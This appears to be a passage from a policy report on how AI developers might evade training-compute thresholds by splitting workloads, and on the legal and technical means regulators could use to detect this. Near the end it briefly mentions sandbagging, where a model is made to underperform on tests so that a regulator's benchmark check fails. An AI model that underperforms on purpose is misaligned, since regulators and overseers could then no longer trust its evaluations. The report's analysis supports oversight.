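10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of this, 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained, far below the European threshold. But with low-communication training, a developer could combine the unexplained compute at several sites. Seven such clusters would leave almost 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is above the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained compute across all of a developer's clusters, or across all clusters in a country if they couldn't rule out cooperation between companies.

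The estimate of the total can also be wrong. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation but the operator persuaded inspectors that its jobs could reach only 30%, a quarter of the computing would go uncounted. In this example that is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the 5% that inspectors couldn't verify. Baker and colleagues therefore call for better ways to predict how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster. They also want tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

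Baker and colleagues warn that developers could probably get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. The scheme is meant for workloads that use thousands of chips for several months, so it spares small users. The researchers treat finding hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task, and suggest intelligence work and whistleblowers for it. Compute accounting can't replace a registry, because it covers only the clusters that inspectors know about.

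### Whether AI computing can be singled out

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller objects that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing. If he is right, AI compute can't be registered separately. The same chips and networks also serve science, graphics and business software worldwide, so a rule strict enough to catch every training run would regulate computing in general.

Defenders of compute rules reply that large-scale AI still needs unusual hardware. Ansari says three properties make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable (large runs use a lot of power in physical buildings), excludable (governments can restrict access to the best chips) and quantifiable (in FLOP). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. Advanced chips also have very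 fast memory, which ordinary computers lack and which often accounts for nearly half the chips' cost.

The history of volunteer computing supports this reply. Folding@home, a project in which members of the public lent their computers to medical research, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10^18 operations per second. About 1,000 H100s have the same peak speed. Even this comparison overstates how useful the home computers would be for training a model, because that task suits scattered machines much less well. A developer aiming for 10^26 FLOP will find it far easier to buy specialised chips, which come from a handful of companies.

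Mueller's objection is stronger against rules for small clusters. Nobody assembles 100,000 H100s for general office work, but sixteen H100-equivalents may belong to a hospital, a film studio or a university department. The number of such owners will grow as single servers become more powerful. Relying more on small clusters to catch split training therefore means regulating more ordinary computing.

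### Privacy, security and cost for small users

A registry would show how much computing power each company owns, which competitors and spies would like to know. Location checks add only limited risk because they are accurate to 20 miles, which is enough to identify a region but not a building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that signal-delay checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim is more plausible for checks that only exchange signals than for Nvidia's software, which also sends readings from customers' servers to Nvidia.

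New chip features can also create weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could compromise the systems the chips run. The danger seems greater for licences, because whoever controls their renewal can switch off other people's computers. An attacker who took over the licensing system could shut down hospitals and banks, and a government could use the system against its critics. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

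The cost of registration depends mostly on the size below which clusters are exempt. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and is needlessly strict for the current laws. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and eight years to perform 10^26. A national regulator could exempt anything smaller and still learn of every site that could cross the European threshold on its own within nine months.

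To deal with splitting, the regulator could apply that limit to all the chips an owner controls, not to each site. A company with five sites of 900 chips each would then have to register all of them, while a university with 64 chips would not have to register. The regulator would need to know who controls each company, as it does when it adds up cloud accounts. It could also place most of the paperwork on the few companies that make and distribute AI chips, by requiring them to report large sales. Small buyers would then have nothing to file. Independent owners who pooled their chips would still escape the limit unless the law also covered groups that train a model together.

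## Legal powers to obtain the data and penalise splitting

Running totals, workload classifiers and chip registries all work only if someone hands over records. The laws that set compute thresholds place duties on developers, but compute providers hold much of the evidence that a developer has split its work. A regulator that can question only the developer has to get its evidence from the company it suspects.

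### What regulators can demand today

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that its model has met or will meet the threshold. Most developers of general-purpose models must also document the compute, time and energy that training took. Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse its requests or mislead it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with New York's cap of $1 million for a first violation.

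The Commission can use these powers to test a developer's figures. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware-based and parameter-based totals with a third estimate from energy use, and treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this wouldn't detect fraud, because all the inputs come from the developer. A company that omitted one of its two compute providers from its figures could also omit the matching training tokens, and the estimates would still agree.

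The missing provider's records would reveal the difference, but Article 91 covers only the model's developer. Erben and colleagues think cloud companies could supply the data without much technical difficulty, but they call the legal side "more challenging" and note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. As an alternative, they suggest encouraging developers to ask their providers for records and submit them voluntarily. This would help an honest developer close to the threshold, but a dishonest one could submit one provider's records and not mention the other. The Commission could improve on this by using Article 91 to ask developers for a full list of providers, since a false list would itself be grounds for a fine.

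The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already gives the Commission a wider power. Under Article 67, the Commission can demand information from other businesses that may know about a suspected violation. Similar wording in the AI Act would cover compute providers that do business in Europe.

In California, New York and Illinois, the duties also fall on developers. A state attorney general who is investigating a developer can generally subpoena a provider's records. But providers have no routine duty to report, so the attorney general needs some other reason to open an investigation.

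### How American bank law deals with split payments

American law requires banks, which hold the transaction records, to do the routine reporting. A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must count all its domestic branches as one institution and treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and together exceed $10,000 in a business day. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, it must therefore file a report, whatever the reason for the two visits.

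According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual examiners use to check banks, weekend deposits count towards the next business day. The bank must record the specific identification it checked, such as a driver's licence number, not just "known customer".

Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is a separate crime, even if the money itself is legal. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to cause a bank to miss a report, or to try to, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules. FindLaw's copy of the section gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

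For smaller amounts, banks have to use their judgement. They must file a suspicious-activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more that appear to involve a crime or an attempt to avoid the reporting rules, and they may not tell the customer. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days never triggers the daily rule, but the bank should report the pattern as suspicious. Investigators would then have to establish why the customer did it.

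FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives these reports, presumes in its guidance that separately incorporated businesses are independent, so a bank doesn't add up their cash just because they have the same owner. Facts can show that the businesses aren't independent, as in one ruling where a person owned three incorporated businesses with separate tax numbers and accounts but regularly used money from one account to pay the other businesses' expenses.

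### What carries over to compute

Several of these rules would work for compute with little change. A provider could treat all its data centres as one institution, add up the work it knows it is doing for each customer, and record how it identified them, all without having to judge anyone's motives.

The unit of measurement is a bigger problem. Banks all count dollars the same way, but there is no agreed definition of one computing job. An engineer can run a job for 60 days, or restart it every morning and produce 60 jobs. The duty should therefore refer to chip-hours or FLOP, whose totals hardly change when someone restarts the work.

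A compute provider also has to keep its count open for a year or more, whereas a bank starts a new count every business day. A single identity check at the start is enough for a cash deposit, but for a compute provider it would soon be out of date.

Bank law is also weak where compute structuring would be easiest, because the daily rule doesn't add up deposits at different banks. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of four banks has moved $36,000 without triggering a currency transaction report, and the authorities may not find out unless a bank becomes suspicious. A compute rule with the same gap would miss a developer who split a workload across four providers, so providers or a central register would need some way to match records.

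An offence modelled on structuring should also require prosecutors to prove that someone split the work to avoid a legal duty, because engineers routinely split computing work for ordinary reasons. Innocent people have got into trouble even in cash structuring cases. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that most of the money came from legal sources. A series of jobs just below a threshold would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that someone meant to avoid the duty.

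### Over-reporting

Banks face heavy penalties if they fail to report a suspicious customer, but lose little by reporting an innocent one, so they tend to report when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf. Extra reports can leave investigators worse informed, because they can no longer tell which ones matter.

The Bank Policy Institute represents large American banks, which have an interest in lighter rules. In its 2018 survey, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious-activity reports. This figure probably understates the reports' value because it leaves out those that investigators found useful without contacting the bank. Still, a compute regulator with a small staff couldn't check many false leads for each useful one.

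The problem could be worse for compute, at least at first. Banks can learn what structuring looks like from decades of criminal cases, but no case of compute structuring appears to be public. A provider told to report anything unusual would therefore have to guess. It would be better to give providers a short list of specific triggers, such as a customer refusing to name its owners or giving contradictory accounts of a large job. Providers should also have legal protection when they report in good faith, as banks do.

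### American attempts to regulate compute providers

Executive Order 14110 would have required information from both developers and cloud providers. Besides requiring reports on large training runs and clusters, it directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The department published two proposals to carry out the order.

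In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not cover American customers, so a domestic developer could have split its work among American providers without any of them having to verify its identity.

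In September 2024, the department proposed quarterly reports from American companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. A cloud company would have reported the clusters it owned, but not the jobs its customers ran on them. The government would therefore have known where large-scale training was possible, but would have relied on developers to report the training itself.

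President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither proposal appears to have become a final rule before or since. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, which Trump did not revoke, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the reports on training runs.

Congress has since concentrated on China. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had still not passed it by mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress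 convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Overwatch Act may become law sooner. According to Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act. Lau and colleagues report that the Overwatch Act's updated text would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

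| Measure | Who would have to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers, cluster owners and cloud companies | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | American cloud companies with foreign customers, and their resellers | Apparently never finalised |
| September 2024 proposal | American developers and cluster owners | Apparently never finalised |
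| Remote Access Security Act | Companies that offer remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House but not the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Chip sellers and companies that offer remote access to Chinese customers | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 |

None of these measures would make American providers add up a domestic developer's jobs.

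### An export rule that adds up linked sites

The closest existing example of a law against split computing is the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. It requires a licence once these data centres give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of processing power. The department's export-control bureau says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

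The limit applies to chip capacity, not completed work. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A capacity limit this low removes the need to decide what each job is or how long to keep counting its compute, but it also covers customers who never train a large model.

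A data centre operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two such sites with 500 H100s each would count as having 1,000. It is less clear whether the definition covers sites that exchange model updates only occasionally, as in low-communication training.

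The rule also covers any customer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of the listed countries. Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone from those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. National Law Review quotes the stated aim of preventing avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is stronger than the bank rule on adding up cash, under which a bank that asks fewer questions may have less to report.

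National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule covers access through an intermediary and can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that operators may struggle to determine who benefits when customers share machines and work moves between sites.

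The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. A court could conclude that the department's earlier advice was correct. Lawmakers who want reports from compute providers would do better to grant the power explicitly than to leave an agency to infer it from an older law.

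### Three related companies and one model

Suppose a parent company has three subsidiaries. The first trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second and third each continue the training with another 4 × 10^25, all using chips rented from different providers. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold. But the state laws refer to the original training run and to later modifications by "the developer". On a narrow reading, the third subsidiary would count the first one's run and its own work but not the second one's, so its total would be 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

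EU rules are stricter in this case. If the group did the same at a tenth of the scale, the second and third subsidiaries would each use more than one-third of the original model's compute and so take on a provider's duties. The third subsidiary would then have to count the compute used to produce the parameters it started from, bringing its total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold.

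A general anti-avoidance clause would let the regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose was to stay below the threshold. Under the EU's 2016 directive against tax avoidance, tax authorities can similarly ignore arrangements that have no valid commercial reason and exist mainly to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. In the example, the regulator would treat the three subsidiaries as one developer if it could show that the group had divided the work mainly to avoid the threshold. The group might reply that the subsidiaries were years old and had different specialists, and the case would then depend on internal documents. The clause could catch techniques that the law's drafters had not foreseen, but honest developers would find it harder to know in advance what was allowed.

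An attribution clause would settle the same case without evidence of motive. It would require the developer to count all compute that its affiliates and contractors put into the model. California and New York already add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own when deciding whether it is large enough for the heaviest duties, so extending this to compute would be a modest change. The clause should cover only work on the same model. Otherwise, a group whose subsidiaries trained three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each would appear to have crossed the threshold.

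Defining an affiliate is the difficult part. If the clause required majority ownership, a group could reduce its stake in a subsidiary to 49% and keep control through contracts. A test of actual control would prevent this, but it would not cover independent companies that train a model together. American securities law treats people who act as a group in buying shares as one person for disclosure purposes. A compute law could likewise treat companies that jointly train a model as one developer, and make each of them responsible for reporting unless one files for all.

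A duty on providers to report suspicious patterns would be less effective in this example. Each provider sees one customer using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is large but legal. It may notice that the customer brought a partly trained model, but many companies that fine-tune open models also bring a trained model. If all three subsidiaries used the same provider, shared directors or payments from one bank account might arouse suspicion. Even then, the report would only prompt an investigation, and the regulator would still need one of the other two clauses to establish that the subsidiaries had breached a duty.

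| Drafting tool | Three subsidiaries of one parent | Three independent partners | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anti-avoidance clause | Covered if the purpose was avoidance | Covered if the purpose was avoidance | Why the companies divided the work |
| Attribution clause | Covered | Covered only if the clause includes joint projects | Control or cooperation, and work on the same model |
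| Duty to report suspicious patterns | May produce a lead | Less likely to produce a lead | Nothing at first, but it must investigate the report |

Attribution should be the main rule, because developers can apply it before they start and the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Providers should report large customers' total compute to help the regulator find splits, and suspicion-based reports should be a small supplement. An anti-avoidance clause is worth having for arrangements that the attribution rule misses, provided that it usually requires the developer only to comply and reserves penalties for those who lied or concealed evidence.

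Penalties also have to be large enough to deter splitting when most splits go undetected. If a company expects a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $100,000. At the same odds, the €600 million maximum for the hypothetical European company would have an expected cost of €60 million, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine tied to turnover or to the cost of the training run would remain a deterrent as projects grow.

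### Customer confidentiality and trade secrets

Records of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, reveal less than its code or data, but they are still sensitive. A competitor that learned how much compute a company was renting, and since when, could guess when that company would release its next model. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could.

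The law may also bar providers from sharing data voluntarily. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customers' records to the government. They can share the records if the customer consents or the government makes a formal legal demand, and a new law requiring the reports would also allow it. Erben and colleagues suggest asking customers to release their own records, which would also avoid this restriction, but a developer with something to hide can refuse.

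The law can limit what providers disclose. A routine report needs only the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, and the dates. The regulator could ask for network measurements if total compute came close to the threshold. It could ask for code or training data only in an inspection with a right of appeal. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains through enforcement, and the same protection should apply to providers' records.

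Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious-activity report, because a warned customer could destroy evidence. Compute providers would find this secrecy harder to keep, because they often have to ask a customer about a job before they can tell whether anything is wrong. Routinely questioning every large customer would reduce the problem, since customers could not infer from the questions that the provider had become suspicious.

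### Providers and countries outside the rules

A reporting duty in one country gives some customers a reason to rent compute elsewhere. Tan argues that identity checks would raise cloud companies' costs and reduce their revenue, and that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American conditions. Host governments may also object to another country's regulators questioning companies on their territory.

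Moving a frontier training run is not easy, however. Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Tan reports that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years. Either way, providers have a lot of money at stake. China's Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 45 times the limit in the new export rule. A compute threshold would burden providers much less, because they would only have to report such a customer and could keep its business.

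Rules that cover only some places can also shift workloads to the places they leave out. The November rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review. Chinese companies could rent there instead, as Tan expected they might if Washington restricted only foreign data centres. That would defeat a policy of denying them compute. But it would help a regulator that mainly wants to know who is training large models, since it has more legal power over domestic providers.

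Ownership rules can also cause conflict. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Tan says the dispute was also about tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. An attribution clause in a safety law should provoke less opposition, because it doesn't single out a country and only requires companies to report.

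The EU can't inspect most of the world's data centres, but as a condition of selling a large model in Europe, it could require the developer to name every provider that contributed compute and submit each provider's signed records, wherever the work took place. If a foreign provider refused to supply its records, the Commission could presume that the model was above the threshold until the developer produced other evidence that it wasn't. A developer could still leave out a provider, but it would have to lie to a regulator that can fine it, and anyone at that provider who knew about the work could expose the lie.

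## Other triggers and reports that back up a compute threshold

A developer that splits a training run can hide some facts about it more easily than others. Suppose a company divides 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP among four compute providers under four names, so that each sees only 3 × 10^25. The company still pays about $84 million for the computing, at the $7 million per 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite. The finished model performs as well as if the company had trained it openly. Its parameter count and the amount of training data imply the true total, and the employees who moved the work between providers know what they did.

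A regulator that follows up several of these traces is more likely to detect a split workload than one that relies on adding up jobs. If four independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing the split, the company would evade all four 24% of the time (0.7^4). In practice the checks aren't fully independent, because shell companies that hide a customer from its providers can also hide its spending, and a developer that understates its chips can understate its training data to match.

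### Company size as a trigger

An entity-based trigger applies to a company because of its size or spending, not because of one model's training compute. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply a $500 million revenue test only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. The test is therefore not a separate entity-based trigger, and a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if none of its models used more than 9 × 10^25 operations.

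When a law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, a developer can escape them by staying below either threshold. If either were enough to trigger the duties, it would have to stay below both. California moved towards requiring both while debating its bill. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. In AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

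Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose making the company the main trigger. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier systems.

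Splitting one project among jobs, providers or sites doesn't reduce what the company spends on it. A spending trigger also captures failed experiments, synthetic data and other work that a compute rule may leave out. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1 models, which appeared around the time California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold of 10^26. A trigger based on OpenAI's spending would still have covered it.

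Regulating the company also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could regularly report dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its systems. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball adds that future models may keep learning after release, which would leave developers with no finished model whose compute they could total.

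The main drawback is that the trigger covers companies that spend heavily on harmless research. The trigger also depends on how a company classifies its spending. The sample wording refers to work *intended* to develop or train advanced models, so a company could describe some of that work as ordinary product engineering. A test based only on compute spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an option, would be easier to check against invoices.

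They expect a spending trigger to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. That is probably true of the list of frontier companies, but not of their spending. If a company's spending grew fourfold in a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic's compute spending, it would go from $250 million this year to $1 billion next year.

### Whether a published number invites evasion

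In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball argues that developers can use a published threshold to work out how to avoid it. His example is a rule that makes data centres check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. A customer can avoid the check by dividing the training into three, four or many more parts, each below the limit. Ball wasn't particularly worried that leading companies would do this, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether a developer could split training among data centres owned by different companies.

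His argument is persuasive against a limit that applies to each facility separately, but weaker against a law that counts all the compute used for a model, because splitting a workload doesn't lower the legal total. A regulator can also publish the threshold for legal duties but keep confidential some of its criteria for choosing whom to investigate.

A spending trigger is also a published number, so companies can divide their spending to stay under it. Three companies that spend $400 million each would all stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Under banking rules, regulators look at whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat closely connected companies as a single employer. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts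 at evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems right for a famous company that moves half its researchers into a new subsidiary, but less so for several new companies that nobody has reason to connect.

Illinois's definition of a developer is a promising way to cover joint projects. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". On a natural reading, three independent companies that train one model together are a single developer and have to count all their compute. SB 53's own definitions include no similar wording. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, so no court has yet interpreted this definition.

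From the same date, large frontier developers in Illinois must file an annual disclosure statement. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer. Regulators could compare these names with the owners behind cloud accounts. But the duty applies only to companies above both the compute threshold and the revenue test, so a developer that stayed under the compute threshold by splitting its workload would also avoid this disclosure.

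Small but capable developers are a harder problem for a spending trigger. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $1 billion buys 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 14 times the American threshold. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP for about $70 million and stay far below the trigger even after paying its researchers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest large investments in protecting critical infrastructure and, if the number of companies is manageable, a separate entity-based regime.

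A spending trigger therefore works well alongside a compute threshold but poorly in place of one. It covers rich companies whose models stay or appear small, while the compute threshold covers less wealthy companies that train large models.

### Designating models below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify.

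Reach is a useful trigger because splitting the training doesn't reduce the number of customers. A fault in a widely used model can also do a lot of damage, even if the model is small. But reach can be measured only after release, and a trigger based on it could miss a powerful model that a company keeps to itself or sells to ten customers. Counting registered users could also miss some of the most widely used models, because people who download an open model may not register with anyone.

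Designating models by capability covers cases that counting compute misses, such as a student model that learned from a much larger teacher. It mostly takes expert time, since the Commission has to find the model, test it and defend the decision if the developer objects. The developer can delay this by releasing little information. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a legal duty depends on dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. The Commission can reduce this problem by testing publicly available models itself, but it can't easily test models that developers use only internally.

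### Models that seem too strong for their declared compute

Regulators might also use benchmark results to detect a false declaration. Larger training runs tend to produce higher scores, so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's compute from its scores and comparing the estimate with the developer's declaration. A regulator could use this method to spot-check models declared to be far below the threshold without asking for technical secrets.

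Better training methods make this comparison unreliable. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but declared 9 × 10^24, its model would score 0.13 points higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale than the declared compute would suggest. Better methods add about 0.3 points a year among frontier models, so an honest developer whose methods were about five months ahead of its competitors' would show the same gap. Even a tenfold understatement would look like a lead of about 16 months in methods.

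A regulator would also have to compare models of similar age. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model whose compute was accurately reported as 5 × 10^24 FLOP should perform as well as one trained a year earlier with 3 × 10^25. Across Ho and colleagues' full range of estimates for yearly improvement, the older model's compute could have been anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the European and the American threshold.

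Distillation can make an honest declaration look even more suspicious. DistilBERT nearly matched a teacher trained with about 30 times as much compute. If its developers had declared only the student's compute, an inspector might have concluded that they had understated the total by that factor. Using extra compute when a model answers has a similar effect.

A surprisingly high score is therefore weak evidence that a developer lied, but it can be a good reason to examine the model. It doesn't matter for designation whether the capability comes from hidden training, a powerful teacher model or a clever new method. The regulator should ask the developer to explain the result and, if the explanation is honest, base the designation decision on the model's capabilities.

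Developers can defeat the comparison by making a model underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Erben and colleagues also point out that the model a regulator tests may not be the one the developer sells, and that scores change with the wording of the questions. They recommend using a varied set of benchmarks under standard conditions, which makes the result harder to manipulate but doesn't remove the uncertainty about training methods.

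### Comparing two estimates of the same training run

Comparing a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates tests the declaration more directly. Suppose a developer declares that it used 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds, so

10,000 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

It also declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens:

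6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The two estimates differ by only 8%, well within the expected range. Erben and colleagues report that such estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2 when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Even a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 6% higher than the simple formula's result, because the formula ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require.

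If the developer declared 5 trillion tokens instead, the second estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the gap would grow to a factor of 2.6.

| Declared tokens | Declared utilisation | Hardware-based estimate | Parameter-based estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion | 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.1× |
| 5 trillion | 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.6× |
| 5 trillion | 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3× |

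A gap of 2.6 is larger than normal but far below the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance. There may be an honest explanation, such as that the chips ran other jobs during the 90 days or spent much of their time generating attempts for reinforcement learning that don't appear in the token count. A sensible rule would require the developer to explain any gap above 2, and the regulator to review the explanation before making any accusation.

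Waiting for a tenfold gap between the two estimates would leave too much room for understatement. If the true total were 2 × 10^25, understating the tokens by a factor of 2.6 would lower the parameter-based estimate to 7.7 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Averaging the estimates helps, because their geometric mean would still be 1.2 × 10^25. To get below the threshold, the developer would also have to understate the hardware.

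Utilisation is the easiest hardware figure to dispute. The last row of the table shows that declaring 20% instead of 40% removes most of the suspicious gap, and 20% is still within the usual range for large models. The regulator should therefore ask for the measurements behind the figure. Erben and colleagues suggest averages, because complete logs for every chip would be unwieldy. They note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. The provider's invoices can confirm the chips and hours, but not how efficiently the developer's software ran.

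The comparison takes little extra work, since any developer spending millions on training already tracks these figures. But it can't detect chips and tokens that the developer leaves out of both estimates, so the regulator still needs a separate source of information about those.

### Notice before training begins

Early notice commits a developer to a plan that the regulator can later compare with invoices, power use and the finished model. Developers find it harder to predict a consistent story before training than to invent one afterwards. Early notice also gives the regulator time to ask why a project uses several accounts or sites.

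Erben and colleagues list the points at which a developer learns more about its future compute use. The developer plans the hardware 3 to 12 months before training, chooses a design 1 to 3 months before, and does small test runs about 2 to 6 weeks before. It then commits its chips to the final plan. They recommend notification at that point, when the estimate is reliable but the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute. They read this as consistent with the AI Act's two-week deadline for notification.

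The notice would list the chips assigned to each stage, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected completion date. A regulator could also ask the developer to predict the results of later tests. A large error in those predictions would suggest that the developer doesn't understand its model as well as it claims, though it wouldn't prove that the declared compute was wrong.

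Early notice works best for one planned training run. A developer that updates its model continuously may never make a single decision to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues would require such a developer to give notice when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A dishonest developer could still divide the programme into small decisions that each appear to stay below the threshold. An internal budget for a much larger plan would be strong evidence that the developer knew it would cross.

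American law provides less warning. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time the developer releases a model, but no notice of a planned training run. The Illinois disclosure statement comes earlier, because a large frontier developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without one. The statement identifies the company and its owners, which helps a regulator know whom to ask.

### Reports from employees

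Employees may know that several apparently separate jobs belong to one model, which is often impossible to tell from technical records. An engineer may transfer the partly trained model from one provider to the next, and an accountant may pay both bills.

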